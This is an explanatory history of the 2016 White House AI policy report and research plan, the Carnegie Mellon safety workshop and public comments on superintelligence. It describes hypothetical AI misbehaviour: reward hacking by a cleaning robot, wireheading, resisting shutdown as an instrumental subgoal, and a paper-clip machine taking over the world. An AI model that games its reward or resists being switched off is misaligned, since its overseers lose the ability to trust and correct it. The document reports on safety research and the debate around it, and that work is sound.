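# The 2016 White House AI reports and long-term AI safety in the US research plan

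## How the White House came to study artificial intelligence in 2016

In 2016, the last full year of Barack Obama's presidency, the White House spent five months studying what artificial intelligence (AI) could do, what might go wrong with it, and how the federal government should respond. On 12 October it published the results in two documents, both in the name of the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), the body through which federal agencies coordinate science policy. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the policy report, made recommendations on subjects from self-driving cars to weapons. *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), the research plan, set out the kinds of AI research the government should fund.

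In the policy report, the National Science and Technology Council judged that long-term concerns about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "should have little impact on current policy". In the research plan, released the same day, the Council asked for research on keeping machines safe once they can rewrite their own software, including ways to confine them during testing. It listed this work for funding alongside explainable software and defence against hackers. The two positions don't contradict each other, since the Council also favoured some investment in research on longer-term capabilities in the policy report. But someone who read only that report would think the government considered the problem speculative.

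### Who writes a White House science document

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which ran the 2016 effort, is the president's science office. Congress created it in 1976 to give advice, and its role is mostly advisory. Its director in 2016, the physicist John Holdren, had no direct authority over the agencies that carry out or fund research, or over the Office of Management and Budget, which assembles the president's budget. The Congressional Research Service (2016) explained in *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, published that June, that OSTP helps to set research priorities and gives its opinion while agencies negotiate over funding, but the president, the budget director and the cabinet make the decisions. Of the 117 people who worked at OSTP on 1 March 2016, 56 were on loan from other agencies and only 29 were its own political and career staff. Obama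 requested $5.6 million for the office for the coming year. In 2015, the government had put about $1.1 billion into unclassified AI-related research through agencies outside OSTP's control.

President Clinton created the NSTC in 1993. The White House's *Executive Order 12881* makes the president its chairman and includes the vice president and several cabinet secretaries as members. In practice, the Congressional Research Service noted, the council rarely meets with any of them present. OSTP staff and people on loan do the work with agency staff, in five committees and the subcommittees, working groups and task forces beneath them, so it would be wrong to assume that the cabinet met to vote on superintelligence in 2016. The council has no appropriation of its own. *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (Blevins, 2023) explains that the participating agencies cover its running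 costs.

The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) programme, which dates back to a 1991 law, coordinates computing research across federal agencies. An NSTC subcommittee steers it, and a small coordination office arranges the meetings and prepares strategic plans. In 2016 several NITRD groups did work that touched on AI, but none was responsible for coordinating AI research, so the research plan needed a new task force. Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the computer science research at American universities, co-chaired it with Jason Matheny, director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). IARPA funds high-risk research for the US intelligence agencies and was one of the main federal supporters of unclassified AI research.

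*National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Garris, describes a chain of command that ran from the Executive Office of the President to the NSTC, then to its Committee on Technology, and then to a new Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence. Garris, a scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, co-chaired that subcommittee. NITRD's subcommittee was also under the Committee on Technology.

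The NSTC's AI subcommittee, with staff from 20 departments and agencies and seven White House offices, drafted the policy report between May and September. The Committee on Technology reviewed the draft and agreed with it, so the report presents the judgement on superintelligence as that committee's assessment. The AI subcommittee asked NITRD for the research plan, which a NITRD task force drafted between June and September with the agencies' input or approval. The task force drew on a survey of the agencies that invest in computing research, on public comments and on published papers.

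Neither document was binding. In the cover letter to the National Science and Technology Council's research plan, Bryan Biegel and James Kurose, who chaired NITRD's subcommittee, wrote that the plan did not define research agendas for individual agencies, which would continue to follow their own missions and budgets. Adding a line about self-modifying machines therefore had few consequences. That may help explain why the line stayed in the plan, but it does little to explain why it was written.

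### Five terms

Narrow AI is software that does one kind of job, such as translating French or playing chess. All AI in 2016 was narrow. Garris described such systems as learning from thousands of labelled examples, and said that their knowledge does not carry over to other tasks.

The National Science and Technology Council used the term General AI, also known as artificial general intelligence or AGI, for a "notional future AI system" that behaves at least as intelligently as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Such a system could learn to translate French, read an X-ray, and plan a company's budget without engineers building a new program for each task.

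A superintelligence would be a system far more capable than humans in nearly every field. By 2016, chess programs had been stronger than any human player for years, but they were still narrow AI because they were superhuman at only one thing. A superintelligence would have a similar lead in physics, programming, business strategy and persuasion.

Value alignment means making an AI system's goals match what its designers or users actually want. Somebody has to turn what they want into instructions a computer can follow, and the instructions can fail to match the intention. The National Science and Technology Council's research plan listed this safety problem as "goal misspecification". Suppose the makers of a cleaning robot reward it for every scoop of dirt it picks up. The robot will get the most reward by tipping the dirt out and picking it up again. That is a nuisance in a household robot,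 but people who worry about superintelligence are concerned about the same mistake in a machine that its owners can neither outthink nor switch off.

Recursive self-improvement happens when an AI system makes substantial changes to its own software that improve its ability to make further changes. For example, a program that is good at writing programs could rewrite its own code to become a better programmer, then use that added skill to improve its code again. Ordinary training is different, because a program that learns to recognise cats from more photographs does not get better at rewriting itself. Futurism's *What is AI?* traced the idea to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing smarter AI is itself a cognitive task, so a machine better than people at all cognitive tasks would also be better at designing AI. Self-improvement also makes alignment harder,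 because a goal that the designers checked in the first version has to be preserved through many later versions.

### The public argument, 2014 to 2016

In the summer of 2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, which argued that a machine much more intelligent than people could be very dangerous even if nobody intended harm, and that people needed to work out how to control such a machine before building one. The book sold well. Within months Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and the physicist Stephen Hawking were also giving public warnings, and Hawking said AI could end the human race. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and some of the people worried about the dangers of AI. It also published an open letter, which thousands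 signed, calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial".

Unlike the warnings, the letter asked for work that scientists could start on, and the institute began paying for some of it with Musk's money. The machines in question did not exist, so the researchers needed a reason to begin early. A project summary from the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Grant Program* cited the precedent of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who derived the rocket equation in 1903, long before anybody could build a rocket for space. The project's researchers hoped to do something similar for alignment, using toy models and formal theory.

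By the summer of 2016, respected researchers were joining this line of work. MIRI (2016), a small Californian institute that had worked on alignment for years, gave examples in August. Stuart Russell, co-author of a popular AI textbook, was working on the problem with his students, and researchers at Google and OpenAI had just published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of open questions.

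Some of this plainly reached the people drafting government documents. In the policy report's passage on superintelligence, the National Science and Technology Council mentioned science fiction and "recent pronouncements from some influential industry leaders". It named none of them, but Musk is the obvious candidate. In the research plan, the council quoted the research agenda that accompanied the Future of Life Institute's letter, and cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by then a few months old, in the chapter on safety. So on this subject, one group of drafters was responding to the warnings while the other was reading the research proposals. However, the quotation from the agenda is about choosing good behaviour for each application, not about superintelligence.

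In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one, years before many experts had expected it. The White House announced its AI initiative seven weeks later, but the documents offer little evidence that the match prompted it. The policy report's short history of AI covers IBM's Deep Blue and Watson, Apple's Siri and self-driving cars, and omits AlphaGo.

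### From May to December

Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist then serving at OSTP as deputy US chief technology officer, made the announcement on Tuesday 3 May 2016. Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016) reprinted his text. Felten described recent breakthroughs and expected gains in medicine, education and transport, but said that the AI of the day "isn't anything like the general, adaptable intelligence that humans exhibit". He acknowledged that AI systems can behave in surprising ways and that growing reliance on them makes complex technology harder to predict and control, but he did not mention superintelligence. He promised four public workshops, a public report later in the year and a new NSTC subcommittee, which would work mainly to increase the use of AI in government services until the administration left office.

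Press coverage added context that Felten had left out. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, discussed the announcement alongside recent talk of an "apocalyptic threat" from learning machines and remarks on the limits of AI by the government's top long-range researcher. Fortune's *White House Wants to Discuss the Pros and Cons of Artificial Intelligence* said that autonomous computers could be a huge benefit or "an open invitation to technology taking over the world", depending on whom you asked.

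| Date in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 May | Felten announces the workshops and the subcommittee |
| 6 May | The subcommittee's charter takes effect, to run until 31 July 2017 |
| 24 May | Workshop in Seattle on law and governance |
| 7 June | Workshop in Washington on AI for social good |
| 15 June | The subcommittee orders a research plan from NITRD |
| 23 June | Workshop in Palo Alto, an addition to the original four |
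| 27 June | OSTP publishes its request for public comments |
| 28 June | Workshop in Pittsburgh on safety and control |
| 7 July | Workshop in New York on social and economic effects |
| 22 July | The comment period closes |
| 6 September | OSTP releases the comments |
| 12 October | The policy report and the research plan come out |
| 20 December | The White House publishes a third report, on jobs and the economy |

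Felten's text did not promise a research plan, but Garris listed publishing a plan for unclassified AI research among the seven functions in the subcommittee's charter, which dates from three days after the announcement. The order to NITRD followed on 15 June, twelve days before the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for its views in its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) and thirteen days before the Pittsburgh workshop. Neither the request nor the workshop can therefore have prompted the plan, although both came early enough to affect its contents. The subcommittee wanted NITRD to concentrate on research that industry was unlikely to fund.

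The request listed eleven topics, the third of which was "the safety and control issues for AI," and limited each answer to 2,000 words. OSTP received 161 responses. Felten and Lyons (2016) released them in September in *Public Input and Next Steps Future Artificial Intelligence*, where they also announced an AI event at the White House's Frontiers Conference in October. OSTP timed the two documents to coincide with that event.

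The sources differ slightly on dates. A footnote in the research plan dates Felten's post to 5 May, and the plan's cover letter is dated 13 October. But NITRD gave the release date as 12 October, and Popular Science's *The White House Sizes Up The Future Of Artificial Intelligence* reported that both documents came out on the same day. Within a week, the Computing Community Consortium (2016), an association of computing researchers that had co-hosted the Washington workshop, described the research plan to its members as the companion report that had "received less press".

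The third report, the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), followed on 20 December. By then Donald Trump had won the election, and the people who had run the initiative had a month left in office.

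## The Pittsburgh workshop on safety and control

OSTP and its partners held five public workshops on AI between late May and early July 2016. Only the Pittsburgh workshop was about the technical problem of making AI systems safe.

| Subject | Place and date | Co-hosts with OSTP |
|---|---|---|
| AI, law and governance | Seattle, 24 May | National Economic Council, University of Washington |
| AI for social good | Washington, 7 June | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Computing Community Consortium |
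| Emerging topics and benefits to society | Palo Alto, 23 June | Stanford University |
| AI technology, safety and control | Pittsburgh, 28 June | Carnegie Mellon University |
| Social and economic impacts of AI | New York, 7 July | National Economic Council, New York University |

This list comes from the National Science and Technology Council's policy report. The research plan mentions four workshops, as does the University of Washington's *UW to host first of four White House public workshops on artificial intelligence* (2016). The extra event in the policy report's list is the one at Stanford, an evening discussion held during a US government summit on entrepreneurship on campus that week. Stanford News' *At Stanford, experts explore artificial intelligence's social benefits* (2016) reports that it lasted four hours, with 15 speakers and more than 300 people attending. Fei-Fei Li, the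 Stanford computer scientist who co-chaired it, asked whether AI would become a "force of destruction" and said the answer depended partly on broadening gender diversity in her field.

By the Council's count, more than 2,000 people attended the five events in person, and over 3,500 watched the Washington workshop online. An attendee who posted notes on the Pittsburgh workshop estimated that 70 to 100 people were watching at any given time.

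Speakers at the earlier workshops had mostly wanted to leave superintelligence alone. In *The White House Considers the Future of AI*, Conn (2016), who worked for the Future of Life Institute, described how Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, opened the Seattle workshop by arguing that there was ample time to deal with general AI and that people should concentrate on jobs and privacy. Questioned by an audience member, he added that software would behave unexpectedly more often as it grew more complex. In Washington, Stephen Smith presented traffic lights that anticipate traffic instead of reacting to it, and mentioned that an early version had failed to take pedestrians into account. This failure is a small example of what worries people about superintelligence, that a machine will do well at the task its designers described when they have left something important out of the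 description.

### Two days at Carnegie Mellon

Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) said that many technical leaders now saw confidence in safety as the main limit on using AI. Its example was a self-driving car in a highway construction zone on a rainy night. It is even harder to be confident in a system that keeps learning, because its behaviour changes after engineers have tested it and it may encounter learning systems built by other companies. William Scherlis, who organised the workshop, told Spice (2016), in *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*, that there was a "window of opportunity" to make safety part of ordinary engineering practice while that practice was still forming. Neither the workshop announcement nor Spice's mentioned superintelligence.

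The event lasted two days, although the policy report gives only the date of the second. According to the programme in Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions*, Monday 27 June was an "exploratory technical workshop" that the university held with its computer security centre. The speakers included Felten, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, Dario Amodei of Google Brain, Robert Rahmer of IARPA, and Andrew Moore, Tom Mitchell and Claire Le Goues of Carnegie Mellon. OSTP co-sponsored only the public workshop on Tuesday 28 June. Felten and Scherlis gave the welcome, and 17 speakers followed, including Jason Matheny of IARPA, John Launchbury of DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and Andrew Grotto of the National Security Council.

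The main source for what most of these people said is the attendee's notes. The attendee cared about the long-term risks of AI and wrote down what was relevant to them. The notes open with a warning that they leave out much of the mundane material and so make superintelligence look like a more frequent topic than it was. The attendee also talked with about a dozen people who had no connection to organisations working on threats to humanity's survival. The programme confirms the order of the talks and who shared a panel, and a recording of Amodei's talk closely matches the notes.

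Other claims in the notes need more caution. The attendee wrote that almost everyone refused to take long-term safety seriously and that none of them seemed to know the research on controlling very capable machines. When a reader raised this, the attendee admitted not having asked anyone directly. The first claim has better support. In *Transcript*, Conn (2016) said she had watched four of the White House events and kept hearing researchers insist that only short-term issues belonged on the agenda. The same researchers then described their work on control, transparency and bias, which she thought would matter for advanced systems too.

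### The elephant in the room

Horvitz gave the first long talk on Monday, which Microsoft records under the title *Reflections on Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. Most of it was about ordinary machine learning. An AI system relies on a model of its surroundings, and engineers usually try to reduce the errors they can see within that model. Horvitz wanted them to look for "unknown unknowns" as well, by running several models together and investigating any problem that showed up in even one of them. He also discussed wireheading, in which a system that learns from rewards finds a way to trigger the reward signal without doing the work.

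Then he called superintelligence the elephant in the room, which amused the audience, and pointed out that it was the reason some people had come. He said scientists would have to respond to the concerns of the public and of worried experts, but he didn't say whether he found those concerns reasonable. Ten years later, he told an audience at Stanford that safety was becoming more than the makers of AI models could control on their own, according to The Stanford Daily's *Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence* (2026).

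Mallah was the only speaker from an organisation whose main concern was the long term, and he called his subject "medium term" safety. He argued that even a slight mismatch between a machine's values and human ones, on a single parameter, could lead to a very bad outcome, because the quantities a machine learning system adjusts don't correspond neatly to the things people care about. He also discussed instrumental subgoals, such as getting more resources or avoiding being switched off, which a system would pursue because they help with almost any goal. He wanted researchers to extend their methods for verifying machine learning to systems that modify themselves. The research plan published in October has a passage on self-modifying machines, though the idea may not have come from Mallah.

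The audience was polite to Mallah, but the attendee sensed that some people had dismissed him as part of the superintelligence crowd, and noticed that nobody asked him about his talk in the panel that followed. This is weak evidence of a snub, and the same notes contain some evidence against it, since Mitchell, who spoke next, credited Mallah with the point that engineers can't test a learning system in advance in the standard way because it keeps changing.

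### Fear of a frightened public

Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, said he was presenting the consensus of the school's computer scientists. He argued that AI could save many lives in the near future, but that a single accident might scare the public into a freeze on research, because people notice one death and overlook hundreds that were prevented. He was thinking of the next 12 to 24 months. He said researchers and companies would gain or lose together, so they shared a duty not to set off another "AI winter", a period when funding and interest in the field collapse. In the panel discussion, he asked to keep unintended failures separate from superintelligence scenarios.

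On Tuesday, Grotto, the National Security Council's senior director for cybersecurity policy, drew a similar lesson from the history of genetically modified crops. In Europe in the 1990s, he said, the public ignored the crops' large economic and health benefits and focused on a few health incidents that had damaged trust in governments and producers, and the crops never caught on. He concluded that nobody should assume the public will see the benefits of a new technology. In the discussion afterwards, participants said that European farmers who feared being displaced had economic reasons to oppose the crops, and that workers might come to oppose automation for the same reason. If so, explaining the benefits better would have solved only part of the problem.

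The attendee thought that most researchers and officials there shared this outlook. They wanted to prevent accidents because accidents would frighten the public and cost them funding, but they also cared about safety for its own sake and needed systems that worked. The evidence for the worry about funding is the attendee's notes. The broader worry about trust appeared in the university's press release, which Spice opened by observing that AI can help humankind only to the extent that people believe they can trust it.

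This fear gave researchers a reason to work on safety and also a reason to keep superintelligence out of the conversation. If a scare could do the damage without any accident, then people who talked about human extinction were part of the danger. One government contractor told the attendee he was glad that the government wasn't worried about superintelligence. The attendee replied that the strategy makes perfect sense if and only if long-term worries are completely unfounded. That is a little too strong, because preventing accidents with current systems is worth doing either way. But the criticism is right about the public relations, since officials who try to keep people calm will do harm if there turns out to be something to worry about.

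In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) also wrote that accidents could cost AI the public's trust, but unlike those who blamed the public, they called this a "justified loss of trust". On their view, people who stop trusting a machine after it has hurt someone may be judging the evidence correctly, and the remedy is to build better machines.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

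Google had released that paper on 22 June, five days before Amodei spoke. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, his co-author Olah (2016) complained that most earlier discussion of AI risk had been "very hypothetical and speculative". The paper is about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and it illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Such a system learns to maximise an objective function, a formula its designers write to represent what they want. The paper sorts accidents by cause. The formula may be wrong, it may be right but impractical to check often, or it may be right while the system still does damage because of how it learns.

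Negative side effects come from a wrong formula. If the robot is rewarded only for moving a box across the room, it will knock over a vase in its way. The designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but an office contains thousands of other things to break. They could instead penalize change in general by subtracting from the reward some measure *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) of the distance between the room's present state *s*ᵢ and its starting state *s*₀. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that this robot would resist every change, including the ones people make. A better penalty would compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stayed passive, but passivity is hard to define, since suddenly stopping is unsafe when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

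They also considered penalising influence, measured by how much information the robot's choice of action carries about the future. But a button that can cut the power to a million homes offers only two choices, to press it or not, so it would count as just one bit of influence.

Reward hacking also starts from a faulty formula, but here the robot finds a way to score well without doing the job. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can switch off its camera or cover the mess with something opaque. Amodei gave another example in his recorded talk, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The designers notice that the robot uses more detergent when it cleans well, so they reward it for using detergent. The robot then has a reason to use detergent without cleaning, so it pours the whole supply away and cleans nothing.

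Scalable oversight is the problem of training a system when its formula takes too much work to evaluate every time. The cleaning robot should throw away a sweet wrapper but put aside a mobile phone. It could always get this right by asking everyone in the office about every object, but answering would take people about as much work as cleaning the office themselves. The robot has to learn from a few answers when it can decide for itself and when it needs to ask. Amodei said his group had begun experiments on a simple version, in which a learning program finds out its true reward only when it asks, and can ask only occasionally.

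The last two problems can arise even if the formula is right. Safe exploration means learning by trial and error without trying anything disastrous. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Distributional shift means that the world differs from the data the system learned from. A robot trained in a factory may use harsh chemicals in an office, or wash the office dog with soap. Such a system often fails to detect that it is performing badly, and Amodei and his colleagues wanted machines that could recognize unfamiliar conditions and act more cautiously.

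Amodei ended with superintelligence because, he said, the other speakers seemed to have made a tradition of mentioning long-term concerns. His remark suggests that Monday's speakers raised the subject fairly often, even if only briefly. He described the scenarios of writers such as Bostrom, in which a machine told to make paper clips takes over the world to make more of them, as "extreme versions of accident risk". He thought it was too early to work on them directly, since nobody knew what such systems would look like. Andrew Ng, his former boss, had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Amodei largely agreed, but said people can and should study overpopulation on Earth, and that much of what they learn may one day apply to Mars.

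Whether he was right depends on how much of what engineers learn from simple systems applies to very capable ones. The robot that breaks a vase and the machine that ruins a country to make paper clips have the same fault, an objective that leaves out most of what people value. Engineers can test a remedy only on machines that exist. In an interview that Conn published in August, Amodei told Seth Baum, who ran the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, that his disagreement with the people who worried about extreme scenarios was "more tactical". He wanted to be able to try an idea, see which part of a problem was real, and try again.

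Some failures may not appear until a system is clever enough to produce them. Amodei and colleagues wrote that an agent may need to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward in a dangerous way, and that this might explain why so few people had studied the problem. A researcher who tests a remedy on weak agents could therefore get good results for years and learn little about whether it would work on a strong one.

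The approach did succeed in getting sceptics interested, though. In the interview with Baum that Conn published, Amodei said that Etzioni, who had opened the Seattle workshop by putting off the long-term questions, had praised the paper's writers as "the right people asking the right questions". The attendee remarked a little sourly that much of the paper resembled MIRI's work in different language, and that mainstream researchers had received it far better. The remark is partly fair, since the paper credits MIRI with studying a few of the same issues "at a more philosophical level". But the paper also proposes experiments for each of the five problems, and within days of its release people at OpenAI had added a couple of its ideas to their public software for testing learning agents.

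### What the government's researchers wanted

Matheny, who by then was also co-chairing the task force on the research plan, made the most specific requests of any official on Tuesday. He said present and future AI systems need verification, validation, security and control. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that the specification matches what people needed. The cleaning robot that switches off its camera would pass verification but fail validation. Security means protection against attackers, and control means that people can still direct or stop the system. He also wanted systems that outsiders can audit, which is less demanding than requiring a system to explain each decision.

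This matters particularly to intelligence agencies because they deal with rare, high-stakes events that leave little data behind, and machine learning does worst where data is scarce. Matheny added that the world would be safer if governments could judge how fast machine learning was progressing in different places, so researchers needed benchmarks to measure it. He ended by inviting research proposals from anyone, with or without credentials, including small studies that might move his agency "from disbelief to doubt". All four needs would also apply to a superintelligent system, though Matheny didn't have to take a position on superintelligence to make these points.

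Launchbury told the audience that progress in AI comes from sustained government investment. Somebody asked him whether countries racing to build advanced AI should go "slow and secure" or "fast and risky". People laughed, and he answered "fast and secure". He then recalled that secure designs for the internet had once existed, but an open, flexible design had won. This was an odd example, since speed and flexibility had beaten security.

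Sarah Loos of Google said that proving an AI system safe can take an enormous amount of computation, because the number of things it might do grows so quickly. Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said that the field had not paid enough attention to safety. He suggested giving a system several overlapping descriptions of the same thing, so that an error in one would do less harm. On a panel that discussed the government's role, nobody was willing to say that the government should regulate the design of AI systems. The panellists preferred that it work with developers and set standards for certification.

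### What reached the policy report

The clearest borrowing is the cleaning robot example. In its section on safety and control, the National Science and Technology Council wrote that several workshop speakers had referred to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and it reprinted all five of the paper's problems for a cleaning robot. In the Council's version of the fifth problem, the robot moves from a factory to an office, as Amodei planned to say in his talk. In the paper's current text, the robot moves from an office to a factory, so the Council's drafters were probably quoting the first version.

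The report also includes Moore's advice on testing. He had argued that AI software is too opaque for anyone to predict its failures by inspecting it, so developers should list many bad outcomes and write a specialised test for each one. The Council followed this with the case of a photo-captioning program that had labelled some dark-skinned faces "gorilla". General testing missed the fault because the program was accurate on a high percentage of all photos. A test that looked only at how it labelled human faces could have caught it. Moore's method covers only the outcomes developers think of, though, and Horvitz had spent much of his talk on unforeseen ones.

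The Council credited Moore and Amodei to the workshop of 28 June, but the programme lists them as speaking on the 27th, so the drafters drew on the exploratory day as well as the public one. Government staff attended the separate sessions that the co-hosts arranged around each workshop. Felten, who co-chaired the subcommittee that drafted the report, spoke on both days in Pittsburgh.

The Council called the need to connect AI with safety engineering a common theme of the workshop. People who build aircraft, power plants and bridges already know how to assemble evidence that a design is safe and how to manage the remaining risk, but AI was still "as much art as science". The Council wanted AI to become a mature engineering field, and wrote that developers should not deploy a system unless they can be justifiably confident that it is safe and controllable. But the resulting recommendation,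 number 19 in the report, was for AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies to work together on AI safety engineering, and it assigned no task to any federal agency.

That section of the report doesn't mention Horvitz's elephant or Mallah's self-modifying systems. In an earlier passage on superintelligence, the Council argued, much as Amodei had, that the best way to prepare for speculative risks is to tackle the milder ones already visible. It didn't credit him, and the idea was common enough that summer that it could have come from any of several people. Amodei thought it was too early to work directly on superintelligence, but the Council wanted some research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them to begin alongside the work on current risks.

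## What the public told the White House

On 27 June 2016, while Mallah and Amodei were speaking in Pittsburgh, the White House opened the subject to everybody else. The Office of Science and Technology Policy published a request for information (RFI), a formal call for written comments, in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It said it wanted the comments so that it could recommend directions for research. Anyone could answer by web form, fax or post until 22 July, on any of eleven numbered topics:

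1. law and governance
2. ways for AI to benefit the public
3. safety and control
4. social and economic implications
5. the most pressing fundamental questions in AI research
6. the most important gaps in that research
7. the training people will need, and the trouble universities have keeping their AI staff
8. ways to encourage research across disciplines
9. data sets that would speed up the development of AI
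10. prizes and other market incentives
11. anything else OSTP should consider

The first four topics match the subjects of the workshops OSTP had announced in May. None of the eleven topics mentions general AI or superintelligence, so respondents who discussed either brought it up themselves, often under safety and control.

Felten and Lyons released the 161 responses on 6 September. The collection, OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), is very uneven. The American College of Radiology wanted more grants for AI in medical imaging. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI researchers use, described its training courses at length. One respondent sent only a joke about welcoming our new artificial overlords. A software engineer asked for a replacement for the PDF format because machines read it badly, and a truck driver warned that AI research would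 automate one of the most common jobs in the country.

Of 43 responses checked (numbers 1 to 17, 84 to 105 and 108 to 111), 14 plainly discuss general AI, superintelligence or machines escaping human control, leaving out jokes and passing mentions of robots. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, a selection of 14 responses that the institute posted when it welcomed the finished policy report, adds five from outside the 43. FedScoop's *Experts*, a news story about the responses, adds one more. That makes at least 20 of the 161 responses, or about one in eight. If the 43 were typical, the total would be a little over 50, but they probably aren't, because several of the organisations most concerned with the subject have numbers close together. The total is probably between 20 and 50.

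### Requests for research money

Nick Bostrom answered OSTP on behalf of his Oxford group, the Future of Humanity Institute, and a related centre that Oxford shared with Cambridge. He wrote that AI might match or pass human general intelligence in the coming decades. He cited a survey he had helped to run, in which most of the experts expected AI to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person before 2050. He said that without a good deal of research, it might be hard to make such systems behave as their designers intended, and that an accident with a sufficiently advanced one could be a serious risk to society.

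Still, he called regulation on these grounds "extremely premature and undesirable", because the AI of 2016 was nowhere near powerful enough to do that kind of harm. He wanted the government to fund technical research and talk to the groups already studying the risks. The people and groups he named included Stuart Russell, Dario Amodei and the Open Philanthropy Project, which already gave grants in the area. His institute had informally advised IARPA, Matheny's agency.

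Bostrom described four research topics as "shovel ready", a public works term for projects that can start as soon as they are funded.

- **Scalable oversight**, familiar from Amodei's talk, would keep a learning program on course even when people rarely give it feedback or stop altogether.
- **Interruptibility** means that a program does not resist when people try to stop it. A machine that earns reward over time may earn none while it is off, which gives it a reason to keep people away from the switch. Bostrom's institute had just worked with DeepMind on ways to remove that reason.
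- **Reward hacking** was also in Amodei's talk. Bostrom's example was a program that causes problems so that it can collect the reward for solving them.
- **Value learning** means working out what people want without asking them, even though people are not perfectly rational. A program that watches someone smoke while she is trying to quit should not conclude that she wants more cigarettes.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* does not include interruptibility or value learning among its five problems. Interruptibility in particular matters more as machines grow more capable; a household cleaning robot can't stop people from switching it off. Value learning is close to the value alignment that the research plan would ask for in October, but that alone doesn't show that the drafters got it from Bostrom.

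MIRI, the Californian alignment institute, sent two responses. Andrew Critch, one of its researchers, wrote in a passage MIRI reprinted that machine learning had advanced quickly because researchers built things and looked at what happened, which is often faster than working out the result in advance. He thought this was a bad way to approach a superintelligent machine, even during testing. He wanted researchers to learn from computer security, where people spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems, and to start developing a theory that would let them reason about such a machine before they switched it on.

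Critch also told OSTP that governments and companies must not race each other to general AI, because a race would leave them less time to solve the alignment problem. He thought a misaligned superintelligence could do far more harm than coming second would do to any of them. He admitted he didn't know how to get them to cooperate. He thought the government could support alignment research, for instance by paying for conferences, "without appealing to public alarmism".

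The other response came from Nate Soares, who ran the institute. In the extracts that MIRI published, he proposed bringing together machine learning researchers, people who prove that programs meet their specifications, and mathematicians who study idealised agents. He hoped they could find very strong guarantees about how advanced AI would behave, stronger than many people thought possible. Like Bostrom, he advised against broad regulation. He argued that experts were very unsure about the future of AI and that AI research could save lives in the near future.

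In the Future of Life Institute's response, Richard Mallah, who had spoken in Pittsburgh, recommended to OSTP that at least 5 per cent of AI funding go to making systems robust, interpretable, safe and aligned with human values. That would have been roughly $55 million of the $1.1 billion the government spent on unclassified AI research in 2015. His colleague Anthony Aguirre sent a second response arguing for public funding. In the part that MIRI quoted, he described a "virtuous cycle" in which research produces valuable products and the products pay for more research. Work on safety and ethics can fall outside that cycle, because it serves the public without necessarily earning anybody a profit. The argument suited its audience, because the subcommittee had already told NITRD to concentrate on research that industry was unlikely to fund.

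Ian Goodfellow replied for OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory less than a year old. He told OSTP that "over the very long term" it would be important to build systems that understand their users' values, and that public funding could help researchers start early. Most of his answer on safety was about problems that already existed. For example, an attacker could alter a photograph of a stop sign so that a program would read it as a yield sign, though no person would notice the change. He said academics found such work hard to fund and publish because machine learning people called it security research and security people called it machine learning. He also warned that countries that got ahead of the United States in AI could "out-smart us", whereas Critch and Mallah wanted to discourage racing.

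Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, cited I. J. Good, who tried in the 1960s to estimate the economic value of an ultraintelligent machine. According to the extract in MIRI's selection, Good noted an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth £100 billion to the economy, and guessed that the machine might be worth a million times as much. He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine could bring a gain or a loss of that size.

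Boeing was the most pessimistic company. Manuel Beltran told OSTP that general AI has "dubious benefits and ominous consequences" and that someone would need to collect data to train it to like humanity. He also had a more practical idea for the nearer term, a separate device that would monitor a drone's flight controls and take over if the software did anything unexpected. A Navy drone had strayed over Washington in 2010 when its control safeguards failed, and Boeing was now looking into such a device. Beltran thought the same approach could later control other kinds of AI. But such a device can only catch unexpected behaviour if its makers know what to expect, and in the same response he called learning systems "effectively untestable".

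### Safety engineering, with and without superintelligence

Google and X, the Alphabet laboratory then working on self-driving cars and delivery drones, were enthusiastic about safety research but said little about where it might lead. X told OSTP that the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* were the right ones for engineers to keep in mind. X discussed all five in terms of building "better and safer real-world products" and did not mention superintelligence. In the passage that MIRI picked out, Google recommended the same paper as an example of "rigorous engineering research", alongside work on bias and discrimination.

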